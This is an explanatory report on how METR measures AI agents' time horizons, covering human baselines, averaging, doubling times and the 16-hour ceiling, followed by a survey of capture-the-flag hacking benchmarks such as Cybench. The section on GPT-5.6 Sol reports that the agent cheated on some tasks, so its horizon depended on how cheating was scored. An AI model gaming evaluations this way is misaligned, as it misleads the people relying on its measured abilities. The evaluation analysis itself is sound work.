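Witkin objects that people paid by the hour earn more by working slowly. The bonuses partly correct for this. Suppose the rate is $80 an hour and the average time is three hours. A baseliner who succeeds in two hours and is the fastest earns $520 ($160 in wages and $360 in bonuses). One who takes four hours earns $440 ($320 in wages and a $120 bonus). But someone with no chance of being fastest still earns another $80 by taking an extra hour, unless they have another task to move on to.

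Kwa and colleagues thought their payment scheme created the opposite problem by encouraging people to guess quickly or give up early, so that they could move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. The number of failures fits this, but it can't show whether the people who succeeded were also working slowly.

Kwa and colleagues count 286 successes in 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, but their appendix gives the same 286 successes out of about 460 attempts at HCAST. Between 38% and 49% of the attempts failed or broke the rules, depending on which total is used. On the longer tasks, the success rate was often below half.

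They also fitted METR's success curve to the baseliners' results. The baseliners' 50% time horizon was only about an hour and a half, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues consider this artificially low, because many people failed through boredom, interruptions or a lack of the right expertise. Taken literally, it would mean that a typical baseliner fails most of the tasks that METR calls four-hour tasks.

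Even a successful attempt includes time that has little to do with the task's difficulty. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts. On tasks of five to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Across the recordings, they also spent over a quarter of their time looking up things they had forgotten, such as how to forward a network port. An agent reads the instructions almost instantly and rarely needs such reminders. Uneven reading time would weaken the relation between human time and difficulty, which may partly explain why Nguyen and Fithian found half-hour tasks barely harder for agents than two-minute ones.

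### Averages and failed attempts

When several people complete the same task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times. For two people, this is the square root of the product of their times. If one needs an hour and the other needs four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary arithmetic mean is (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5 hours.

The geometric mean treats times as ratios, so someone who takes twice as long as usual balances someone who takes half as long. Completion times tend to vary in this way, with a few people taking much longer than the rest, and Kwa and colleagues found that the geometric mean predicted agents' success better. Kwa estimates that the arithmetic mean would make task lengths about 25% longer, which would lengthen every agent's horizon by the same proportion with no change in what the agents can do. METR's choice of average matters less than using the same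 one throughout.

Leaving out failed attempts has a less uniform effect. Suppose a third person works on the same task for six hours and gives up. METR drops that attempt, so the task still counts as two hours long. But the third person evidently needed more than six hours. Even if six hours had been enough, the geometric mean of the three times would be the cube root of 1 × 4 × 6, or about 2.9 hours. Statisticians call this kind of reasoning survival analysis, because medical researchers use it for patients who are still alive when a study ends. The researchers know only that those patients lived at least that long.

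People who finish a task tend to be those who can do it quickly, so counting only successful attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are. The effect is larger on long tasks because more people fail them. Kwa and colleagues are therefore less confident in their longest times, and think they may be underestimating both what agents can do and how quickly agents are improving.

They dropped the failures anyway, for two reasons. Working out how the chance of success rises with time would take many more attempts per task than they could afford. And a person who quits out of boredom, or because he was assigned a cryptography problem and knows no cryptography, reveals little about how long the task takes someone suited to it. Treating every failure as evidence of a long task would therefore overestimate the lengths. The right figure is presumably between that overestimate and the figure from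 successful attempts alone, but nobody can calculate it without knowing why each person stopped.

### Four hours for whom?

The programmer in the sales-report example needed four hours because she had never seen the old program. The person who wrote it might need much less. Kwa and colleagues tested how much familiarity with the code matters, using five recent issues (reported bugs or requested changes) from one of METR's own code repositories. They split one issue in two, making six jobs. The maintainers, who work on the code regularly, did the jobs as part of their normal work, and METR hired outside contractors to attempt the same ones. METR has times from both groups for four of the six.

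| Job | Maintainer | Contractor | Contractor's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair a plotting step that stopped with a missing-file error | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | Ready to use |
| Correct the weighting in a bootstrap calculation | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | Needed changes first |
| One half of the divided issue | 5 minutes | 69 minutes (on a slightly different version) | Ready to use |
| Add simple comments to ten program files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | Usable, with small flaws |

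The contractors took about five to 18 times as long as the repository's maintainers. They spent much of the extra time learning the tools and methods that the maintainers used every day. One contractor had to find out that DVC is a program for keeping track of data files.

The contractors' times were also the better guide to how well agents performed. None of the three models that Kwa and colleagues tested completed the job of adding comments in about 30 attempts. That would be surprising if the task took five minutes, but not if it took an hour and a half, because the strongest of the three, OpenAI's o1, had a 50% horizon of about 39 minutes. However, the models and the contractors seem to have struggled for different reasons. The models knew the tools well but had trouble with the wider context of a large codebase.

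A "four-hour" task is therefore one that takes a capable newcomer about four hours. At the ratios in this test, a maintainer would need 13 to 48 minutes. That range is probably too low for METR's suite, whose tasks require little background knowledge, so an insider would have less of an advantage. The test also covers only four jobs in one repository. Still, the horizon is closer to the time a new hire or outside contractor would need, so it is a poor estimate of how much time an agent could save a company's experienced staff.

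### Witkin's objection to the sample

Witkin criticises the tasks as unrealistic, but considers the baselines a much more serious problem. METR recruited its 140 HCAST baseliners mainly through its employees' professional networks, and they made 563 attempts. The original time-horizon paper used 286 successful attempts and 97 HCAST tasks, from which Witkin estimates that each task had about three successful attempts. He argues that nobody can work out how long software engineers in general take from three people in the same social circle, and calls the practice "unscientific in the extreme".

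Three successful attempts per task is an average over tasks that differ a lot. Twenty-one of the HCAST tasks had only estimated times, so the other 76 averaged nearly four successful attempts each. The times for those 76 tasks are therefore slightly better supported than they would be with three attempts each, but the suite as a whole is less well supported because it includes the 21 estimates.

Witkin is right that the times don't represent software engineers in general. Kwa and colleagues don't quite claim that they do, since they say a time horizon is always relative to the baseliners' skill and background knowledge. Kwa adds in the January note that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than METR's baseliners. But journalists rarely mention these caveats, and "tasks that take humans five hours" sounds like a claim about people in general. If METR's contacts are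 better than the average engineer, as their education suggests, the bias makes agents look less capable, because average engineers would take longer on the same tasks and so give the agents longer horizons.

The small number of attempts affects the trend less than it affects the estimated length of any single task. Kwa and colleagues multiplied every task's length by a random factor drawn from the actual spread in baseliners' times, and repeated this 10,000 times. The growth rate hardly changed. Random errors in different tasks mostly cancel out, and an error of a factor of two or three in a few tasks is small when task lengths vary by a factor of about 10,000.

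This is a good answer to the objection that the sample is too small, but it doesn't address bias, because random factors can't imitate an error that affects short and long tasks differently. If METR's network is full of people who are unusually quick at small programming jobs but no better than others at day-long ones, the measured gap between short and long tasks would be too wide, and random noise wouldn't reveal it.

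### Tasks too long to time

METR would ideally pay several people to complete every long task, but the cost rises quickly with task length. If half of all attempts fail, three successes take about six attempts. Six attempts at a 30-hour task cost $13,500 at $75 an hour, before bonuses. For a task that takes a working month of 167 hours, they cost about $75,000 and take about 1,000 hours, which is two fifths of the human working time in the original paper. Few professionals could also take a month off from their jobs to do such a task.

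RE-Bench avoids the problem by fixing the time instead of measuring it. Every person who stays to the end produces a usable result, but the benchmark's designers have to choose the length of the task in advance. The baseliners were also allowed to use AI tools. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, an analysis of a different benchmark, gives this as a reason that METR's horizons may be too low, because people with AI help finish sooner. On RE-Bench the time was fixed, so the help would instead have raised the score that an agent has to match, which would also make the horizons too low.

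METR's researchers estimated the time for the 21 HCAST tasks that had no successful baseline. They used test runs by people who hadn't followed the strict rules for baselines, and compared the tasks with similar ones that somebody had completed. The later METR suite behind Kinniment and colleagues' November 2026 results includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and Newsroom America describes these times as estimates.

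Another METR project shows how researchers can estimate work that nobody timed. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. Over about two years, they cut the training time from 45 minutes to less than two. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR estimated the human effort this took by interviewing two of the most active contributors and, separately, by having Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the work behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for every 1% gain in speed.

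The agreement is encouraging, but METR still calls the figure very uncertain. The contributors said most of their time had gone into ideas that didn't work. Those hours leave little trace in the finished code, so anyone who estimates a task's length from its solution could easily put it far too low. Two people's memories of months of volunteer work are also an imprecise record. The WeirdML analysis uses a language model's estimates for all of its human times. This is cheap and consistent, but any error in the model's estimates of long projects would skew the times for every long task in the same direction.

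### How bad estimates could look like acceleration

Tom Cunningham, a colleague of Kwa's, pointed out that most of METR's longer tasks have no human baselines. If the time estimates for these tasks are systematically too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

Errors in estimated task lengths can change the doubling time even when the agents pass and fail the same tasks. Suppose one model has a horizon of one hour, where METR has timed most of the tasks, and another, released nine months later, has a horizon of eight hours, where METR has mostly estimated their lengths. The doubling time is three months. If the long tasks really take people half as long as METR thinks, the doubling time is four and a half months, and if they take twice as long, it is a little over two months.

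An error in a recent model's time horizon can greatly change the estimate of the latest year's progress but has little effect on the six-year trend. Kwa and colleagues put GPT-2's horizon at two seconds and that of OpenAI's o3 at 110 minutes, a difference of nearly twelve doublings. Halving the figure for o3 would remove only one doubling and lengthen the doubling time between the two models by about 9%.

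If the estimates are all too high by the same factor, the false acceleration is temporary. Horizons jump when the best models move from the timed tasks to the estimated ones, then grow at the true rate again. If the estimates are too high by a larger factor for longer tasks, the error grows with the horizons, and the trend keeps looking too fast.

Kwa and colleagues may have seen a case of this when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs from open-source software. Its task lengths are engineers' estimates of how long a colleague with a few hours' experience of the code would need. For the easiest bugs, these estimates were well below the times METR's contractors took. This makes the weaker models' horizons too short, so growth looks faster than it is. Horizons doubled about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for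 models from 2024, and Kwa and colleagues suggest that the estimates may explain the difference.

It is unclear whether METR's lengths for its own long tasks are too long or too short. Dropping failed attempts makes the measured lengths too short, which would hide some of the acceleration in AI progress. Barry's audit suggested that random errors make the longest tasks look longer than they are, which would exaggerate the acceleration. The fall in the doubling time from 109 to 89 days with Time Horizon 1.1 could therefore overstate or understate how much progress has sped up, depending partly on how well METR guessed the lengths of the tasks it added.

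## What have time-horizon measurements found, and when do they stop working?

In METR's first results, published in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the time an expert needed for a task strongly predicted whether a model would succeed, with more failures on longer tasks. The models of early 2025 passed almost all of the shortest tasks but couldn't reliably do fairly low-skill computer work, such as that of a remote executive assistant. METR suspected that on longer tasks the models mostly had the knowledge for each step but struggled to string many steps together.

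Between March 2023 and November 2025, the longest 50% horizon grew about ninetyfold, from 3.5 minutes to more than five hours. The figures up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's January 2026 recalculation with the Time Horizon 1.1 suite. They predate a March 2026 correction that shortened recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | March 2026 correction |
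|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | Before |
| GPT-4 (later version) | November 2023 | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 minutes | Before |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3 to 10 minutes | Before |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes | Before |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes | Before |
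| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1 hour 41 minutes | 58 minutes to 2 hours 50 minutes | Before |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours | Before |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes | Before |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | After |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Added May 2026 | At least 16 hours | Too long for the suite to measure | After |
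| GPT-5.6 Sol | Measured June 2026 | 11.3, about 71 or over 270 hours | None of the three is robust | After |
| GPT-6 Astra | Reported November 2026 | About a working week | – | After, with new tasks |

Some of these figures differ from those METR published earlier. For instance, GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite, and METR's FAQ still uses that number.

The series also has gaps. METR remeasured only 14 of the 33 models that had horizons on the original suite, partly because developers had withdrawn some and others had never been near the record. In May 2026, METR had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. METR publishes a model's horizon once the model is public and METR is confident in the estimate, and it warns against treating its results as a complete record of the most capable models. If METR skips a model that would have set a record, the chart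 shows that level of ability arriving later than it did.

### Why the published doubling times differ

METR's doubling times range from about three to seven months. Most of the difference comes from the choice of period, and some from the choice of tasks.

| Models included | Task suite | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | Original | 196 days | 162 to 223 days |
| 2023 onwards | Original | 165 days | 129 to 211 days |
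| 2023 onwards | Time Horizon 1.1 | 131 days | 107 to 161 days |
| 2024 onwards | Original | 109 days | – |
| 2024 onwards | Time Horizon 1.1 | 89 days | – |

These differences become large over a year, in which horizons grow about 3.6-fold if they double every 196 days and about 17-fold if they double every 89 days. The choice between a 50% and an 80% success threshold affects projected growth far less, since Kwa and colleagues found nearly the same doubling time for both.

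Time Horizon 1.1 made growth look faster because it lowered the old models' horizons and raised the new ones'. The horizons of the two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. Opus 4.5's horizon was 54 times as long as the first GPT-4's on the original suite (5.7 doublings) and 91 times as long on the new one (6.5 doublings). The two models were released 986 days apart, so the measured doubling time between them fell from 172 days to 151.

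METR notes that its new doubling time since 2023 lies within the interval for the old one. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the interval shows how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and the new suite keeps 155 of the original 170 tasks, 53 of them revised, and adds 73 others. Even this partial change sped up the trend by a fifth. The March 2026 correction slowed the trend, because it shortened strong agents' horizons and tended to lengthen weak ones'.

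Growth in time horizons may have sped up around 2024. *METR Time Horizons* puts the recent rate at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and attributes the change to reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts. Spending on this training could grow very quickly while it was a small part of the budget, but once it is a large part, it can grow little faster than the whole budget. The forecast was therefore that progress would return to a slower rate in 2026 or 2027.

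Other benchmarks partly support the acceleration. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, found faster growth in three measures but not in WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark. Developers haven't focused recent reinforcement learning on WeirdML's set-up, which may explain the difference, though there was only about a year of earlier data for comparison. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and so supply the rewards. METR's suite has the same bias, so an acceleration there may be little evidence of faster progress on work that is harder to check.

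### When an agent passes the longest tasks

To measure an agent's time horizon, METR needs tasks the agent usually passes and longer tasks it usually fails. The passes set a lower limit on the horizon, and the failures set an upper limit. As agents improve, they fail fewer of the longest tasks, and eventually almost no failures are left to set the upper limit.

A simplified example shows how quickly this happens. Suppose the longest tasks in a suite are ten 16-hour tasks, and the agent's success curve has a slope of 0.6, as in the earlier examples. If the agent passes five of the ten, its 50% horizon is 16 hours. Passing six gives a horizon of 26 hours, seven gives 43, eight gives 79 and nine gives about 200. If the agent passes all ten, any sufficiently long horizon fits the result, and 1,000 hours fits better than 200.

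The first extra pass adds ten hours to the estimate, and the fourth adds more than 120. One lucky attempt or one badly written task near the top of the suite can therefore change a horizon by days of human work. METR's actual calculation also uses the shorter tasks and estimates the slope, but the shorter tasks can only show where the horizon would be if the curve kept the same shape in a range where METR has few tasks to check it.

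METR knew that it had too few long tasks. The tasks behind the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less, according to its February 2026 progress report. Adding more long tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 helped for a while, reducing the top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But METR had measured human times for only five of the new suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or more, compared with six in the original suite.

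The interval widened again for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated the model's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper bound is again more than five times the estimate, because METR's bootstrap resamples the tasks at random and some samples contain few of the long tasks that Opus 4.6 failed. A curve fitted to one of those samples falls to 50% only at a very long task length. The lower bound is less sensitive because the agent passed many tasks of a few hours, and most samples include plenty of them.

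The interval for Opus 4.6 alone is compatible with anything from no progress since Opus 4.5, whose horizon was 5 hours 20 minutes, to more than three and a half doublings in ten weeks. Opus 4.6 was certainly the better agent, since it solved some of the hardest problems in the suite, but as Lee (2026) points out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, nobody could tell how much better. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice its estimate for GPT-5.2, which held the record two months earlier. The jump made AI progress seem to be speeding up, but Lee thought this could be a statistical artifact. He quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

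Cotra, who works at METR, didn't take the 12 hours literally either, but by early March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative. In mid-January she had predicted that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would be under 15. Changing her mind seems reasonable, because although the measurement was too imprecise to predict the year-end figure, the horizon had apparently reached half her predicted length in the first two months.

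### The 16-hour ceiling

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and gave it a 50% horizon of "at least 16 hours". The same day, METR posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task suite. The suite contains some longer tasks, but evidently too few to show where such an agent starts to fail.

Mythos Preview's time horizon of "at least 16 hours" is a lower limit, so it doesn't give a sound doubling time for 2026. Plotting it at exactly 16 hours will tend to underestimate recent growth, and any best estimate above 16 hours relies on the part of the scale that METR considers unreliable.

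Press accounts blurred this differently. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* says Mythos Preview completed some tasks that take skilled people roughly 16 hours. That is a much weaker claim than METR's, because even the agent in the earlier example, with a four-hour horizon, would be expected to complete about 23% of 16-hour tasks.

The 80% horizon remains measurable for longer because it falls at a shorter task length, where the suite has more tasks on either side. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay that criticizes literal readings of horizons, puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at about four hours, well inside the suite's range. Opus 4.6's was a little over an hour. So the growth between the two models was probably real, even though the 50% figures can't establish its size.

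A model's 50% horizon can't be reliably estimated from its 80% horizon because the ratio between them varies too much across models. The models in the original paper had 50% horizons four to six times as long as their 80% horizons, which would give Mythos Preview a 50% horizon of 16 to 24 hours. The ratio for Opus 4.6 was about ten, which would give Mythos Preview about 40 hours.

### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

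The shortage of long tasks also makes cheating matter more. In June 2026, METR published three 50% horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, about 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the agent cheated. METR called none of them robust. It presumably got the lowest figure by counting cheating as failure, the highest by counting it as success, and the middle one by leaving those attempts out.

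The same record on the ten 16-hour tasks can give very different horizons, depending on how METR counts cheating. Suppose an agent passes five honestly, fails two and cheats on three. If cheating counts as failure, it has passed five out of ten and its horizon is 16 hours. If METR drops the three tasks, it has passed five out of seven and its horizon is 46 hours. If cheating counts as success, it has passed eight out of ten and its horizon is 79 hours. If there were also plenty of longer tasks that the agent clearly failed, the scoring of those three would change the horizon much less.

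Scoring cheating as failure makes sense for someone who wants the work done, because the agent didn't do it. But it can underestimate ability, since an agent that cheated might have managed the task without cheating. Leaving those attempts out assumes that the agent's results on other tasks predict how it would have done without cheating, which overestimates its ability if agents mostly cheat when they are stuck. Counting cheating as success measures an agent's ability to get a passing score, which is not the ability in METR's definition.

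Better tasks would help more than a better scoring rule. METR had already rewritten or removed some tasks for Time Horizon 1.1 because they were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol still differ by a factor of at least 24 depending on the scoring rule. Two are far above the 16-hour limit, and the third would make the model slightly weaker than Opus 4.6. An estimate that varies this much can't be used to extend the trend.

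### The November 2026 update

METR published new time horizons on 20 November 2026, in the post by Kinniment and colleagues. Its full title adds that the relevant capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite, TH2, includes tasks estimated to take humans much longer, as well as some judgment tasks. Models did worse on the judgment tasks. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review's account, says that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

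*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. Both figures are rounded and come second-hand from The Information, a technology news outlet, so the table's last row is much less precise than the rows from January.

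The trend METR announced in March 2025 was a doubling about every seven months. Both outlets say that METR's original chart showed a doubling every four months, which is closer to later calculations that leave out the early models. That figure would make the new rate of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, a slight acceleration. The new rate is nearly twice as fast as the original trend, but slower than the 89 days that METR calculated in January for models since 2024. Because the periods and tasks don't match, neither comparison shows whether progress sped up or slowed down during 2026.

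A rough calculation supports the reported rate. GPT-5's horizon was 3 hours 34 minutes in August 2025. If GPT-6 Astra's was a 40-hour working week when OpenAI released it in September 2026, the horizon grew about elevenfold in 13 months. That is 3.5 doublings, or one every 3.7 months. If the working week represents 30 hours of comparable work, the doubling time is 4.2 months, and if it represents 60 hours, 3.2 months.

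The check does compare models across two suites, and the change from the original suite to Time Horizon 1.1 showed how much a change of suite can matter. If the new long tasks are easier for agents than their human times suggest, horizons will have jumped when METR added them. Nguyen and Fithian, whose re-analysis appeared the month before, recommend reading horizons alongside diagnostic plots, particularly when a benchmark grows to include longer tasks. A horizon above the old ceiling means little without such a plot, which can show whether a two-week task is harder for agents than a two-day one.

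Outside estimates give some support for the level. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal index of AI capability to estimate that the most powerful available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. A similar method uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general capability score on which about five points corresponded to a doubling of the 80% horizon among the models METR had measured. These conversions can be made without more long tasks, which are scarce, but they assume that a relation found among shorter horizons continues beyond 16 hours. They would therefore miss any change in how hard very long tasks are for agents.

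### How firm are the rate and the level?

The most complete independent test of METR's figures for how long tasks take humans came nine days after the update. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons, treating task lengths as uncertain. It accounted for tasks with few human attempts, estimated times, and people who tried and failed. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation.

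The horizons themselves changed much more. Including the uncertainty in human times widened their intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter, so a 40-hour horizon could be as short as 17 hours or as long as 92.

ErnestScribbler also estimated that including the failed human attempts METR discards raises horizons by 28% to 47%. METR's audit had suggested that errors in human times make the best models' horizons perhaps 30% too long. If both estimates are right, the two errors roughly cancel, but this would be luck and no reason to trust the published figures more.

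Horizons can also change when METR repeats a measurement with the same tasks. In January 2026, METR moved its tests from Vivaria, its own software, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. On the original tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. In tests on individual tasks, the difference was statistically significant for o3 and GPT-4o but not for Sonnet 4.5, so much of Sonnet's apparent gain may have been chance.

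METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people. If so, the human times on long tasks would be too short compared with those on easy ones, and METR would be understating both the horizons of recent models and how fast horizons grow. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this and has asked METR for the necessary data.

An error in the estimate of today's horizon usually affects a forecast less than the choice of doubling time does. A 40-hour horizon must double about twice to reach a working month of 167 hours. That would take a little over seven months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and more than 13 months if it doubles every 196 days, as in the long-run trend. If the estimate of today's horizon is wrong by a factor of 2.3, the forecast date moves by about four months at the faster rate and eight at the slower one.

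## How do hacking challenges test an AI agent, and what makes such a test valid?

METR's suite includes some hacking challenges, and other evaluators have built entire benchmarks from them. The challenges come from capture-the-flag competitions (CTFs), in which teams earn points by breaking into deliberately vulnerable systems. Each challenge hides a secret string, the flag, which a player should be able to read only after finding and exploiting the weakness.

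A program can mark each attempt by comparing the flag the agent submits with the correct one, so nobody has to judge whether the agent's account of its attack is true. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) turned 40 such challenges into a benchmark. The agent works in a container, an isolated environment that behaves like a separate computer, and the vulnerable server runs in another. Some challenges give the agent a copy of the server's files to study, but the copy contains a dummy flag, so the agent still has to get the real one from the server.

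CTF challenges fall into a few standard categories. Cybench has web security, cryptography, reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), forensics (recovering information from files and records), exploitation of running programs, and a miscellaneous group. Scores by category can be unreliable when a category has few challenges. In *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents*, Shao, Rani and colleagues (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash beat Claude Sonnet 4 at exploitation by 73% to 64%. They called this a clear specialization, but their set had only 11 exploitation challenges, so the two models were one challenge apart.

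Scoring by the flag alone also gives no credit for partial progress. Cybench therefore divides each challenge into subtasks, which are short-answer questions. In one challenge, the first question is which file contains the account credentials, and the fifth is what the flag is. GPT-4o got four of the five right, including the flag. Partial credit can change the ranking of models. OpenAI's o1-preview captured 10% of the flags without guidance but answered 47% of the subtask questions, more than any other model.

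Shao and colleagues instead had a language model grade each attempt on six skills by comparing it with an expert's written solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro got a higher average grade than Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though Pro solved 24 of the 50 challenges and Flash solved 32. Such grades can show where an agent went wrong, but they require judgment, which checking for a flag does not. An agent may lose marks for a good approach that the expert didn't use. The grader was a Claude model, and it gave its highest grades to another Claude model.

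### One attempt or ten

If an agent has a probability p of capturing a flag on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of capturing it at least once in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If an agent has a 20% chance of solving a challenge on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 49% over three attempts and 89% over ten. The same agent can therefore score 20% or 89% on the same challenges, depending on whether the evaluator counts the first attempt or the best of ten.

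The formula works only if the attempts are independent. An agent that always solves two challenges out of ten and never solves the other eight also averages 20%, but it still scores 20% after ten attempts. In Cybench's early tests, GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the challenges with one attempt and 17.5% with three. With an independent 12.5% chance on every challenge, it would have reached about 33% in three attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 17.5% with both one attempt and three.

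Which rule is better depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, a joint test by two security companies, counted a challenge as solved if agents succeeded in some of their runs. On three of the ten challenges, they succeeded in 30% to 60% of runs, at around $2 a run. Dividing the cost of a run by the success rate gives about $3 to $7 per success. Cost per success is a reasonable measure for an attacker who can retry cheaply, but a poor one if a failed attempt would alert the defenders. It is also weak evidence of whether a company could rely on the agent for its own security testing.

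Evaluators also limit the length of each attempt. Zhang and colleagues allowed 15 rounds of action and up to 2,000 tokens (word fragments) of output, but they raised the output limit to 32,768 for o1-preview because it often returned nothing. A failure shows only that the agent didn't find the flag within those limits. On one cyber range, a simulated network that takes many steps to break into, the best models were still improving after 100 million tokens, according to the blog monkfrom.earth, which summarises tests by the UK AI Security Institute.

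### Cybench, from 17.5% to 100%

Zhang and colleagues took their challenges from four competitions held between 2022 and 2024. They wrote a solution script for each one to prove it could be solved. They rated difficulty by first solve time, which is how long the fastest team in the competition took. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes.

First solve time is a more objective rating of difficulty than the points organisers assign before a contest, and it predicted the early results well. Without guidance, the eight models of 2024 captured no flag that took the fastest team more than 11 minutes. At least one of them solved 73% of the challenges within that limit. But a first solve time is closer to a speed record than to METR's task lengths, which average several people's successful attempts. An "11-minute" challenge would probably take a typical professional much longer,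 which matters when evaluators use such times to fit time horizons.

In 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best single-attempt score with the standard scaffold, solving seven challenges (17.5%). By April 2026, models had saturated the benchmark. *Section 3*, a set of notes on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives first-attempt scores of 89% for Claude Opus 4.5, 96% for Sonnet 4.6, and 100% for both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 challenges because of infrastructure constraints. It now considers the benchmark too easy to provide useful information about the best models.

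Scores did rise, but some of the increase may have come from better testing. On Cybench's public leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55% with the benchmark's own scaffold. Opus 4.5, from the same generation, scored 89% in Anthropic's set-up on a slightly smaller set of challenges. Opus 4.5 is the stronger model, but nobody can tell from these scores how much of the 34-point difference is due to the model.

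### Known flaws, live opponents and whole networks

Competition organisers invent most CTF challenges, so a good score may partly reflect skill at puzzles. Other benchmarks use flaws found in real software. *CVE-Bench* (2025) contains 40 web vulnerabilities from a US government database, all with severity scores of at least 9 out of 10. An agent passes if it causes one of several specified kinds of damage, such as making the website unavailable. It gets a description of the flaw in the easier version of the test but has to find the flaw itself in the harder one. Another benchmark, CyberGym, has 1,507 tasks in which agents reproduce known vulnerabilities in open-source software.

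These tests are more realistic than puzzles, but still nobody is defending the target. In an attack-and-defence contest, each team protects one machine while attacking its opponent's identical machine. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 such matches of 15 minutes each between teams of agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4. A team could earn up to 300 points for capturing flags and 200 for keeping its own services running, so it would lose points if it protected its machine by switching everything off.

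The defending agents fixed at least one flaw in 54.3% of cases, while the attackers got into the opposing machine in 28.3%. The defenders' lead disappeared once Balassone and colleagues counted only fixes that left every service running (23.9%), or only cases in which the attackers also never got in (15.2%). They take this as evidence against the claim that AI favours attackers, but the evidence is weak because they gave defenders full control of their own machines and attackers only a network address. With 46 results per role, the lack of a significant difference also doesn't show that the roles are equally easy. More than half of the matches were draws, most often because neither side captured anything.

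Cyber ranges test longer attacks, in which an agent must get through a chain of machines. Evaluators usually count the steps it completes, which serves the same purpose as Cybench's subtasks.

### Challenges with published solutions

Players often publish their solutions after a competition, and these can end up in a model's training data. Zhang and colleagues describe a likely case from another benchmark, the NYU CTF Dataset. A version of Claude 3 beat the median human score on the 2022 finals of a student competition but scored zero on the 2023 finals, which took place after its training data ended. The 2023 challenges may also have been harder, but that alone probably doesn't explain the drop to zero.

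Cybench uses recent challenges to reduce this problem. Nearly half came out after December 2023, the training cutoff for all but one of the models tested, and nearly all the successful runs were on challenges too new for the model to have seen. This no longer protects the test, because every challenge is older than the models that now score 100%. The published challenges also include links to their sources, so an agent with web access could find a solution during the test.

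The best check for memorization is to write new challenges. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, used 17 unpublished challenges at a 24-hour university competition. They ran each of four scaffolds with three Claude models. The best of these 12 combinations earned 4,900 of the 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams, and cost $96 to run. Agents can evidently solve challenges they haven't seen. The result doesn't show how much memory contributes to scores on older benchmarks, because they had no old challenges of matched difficulty for comparison. Picking the best of 12 combinations after the event also somewhat overstates the agents' performance.

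### Passing without solving

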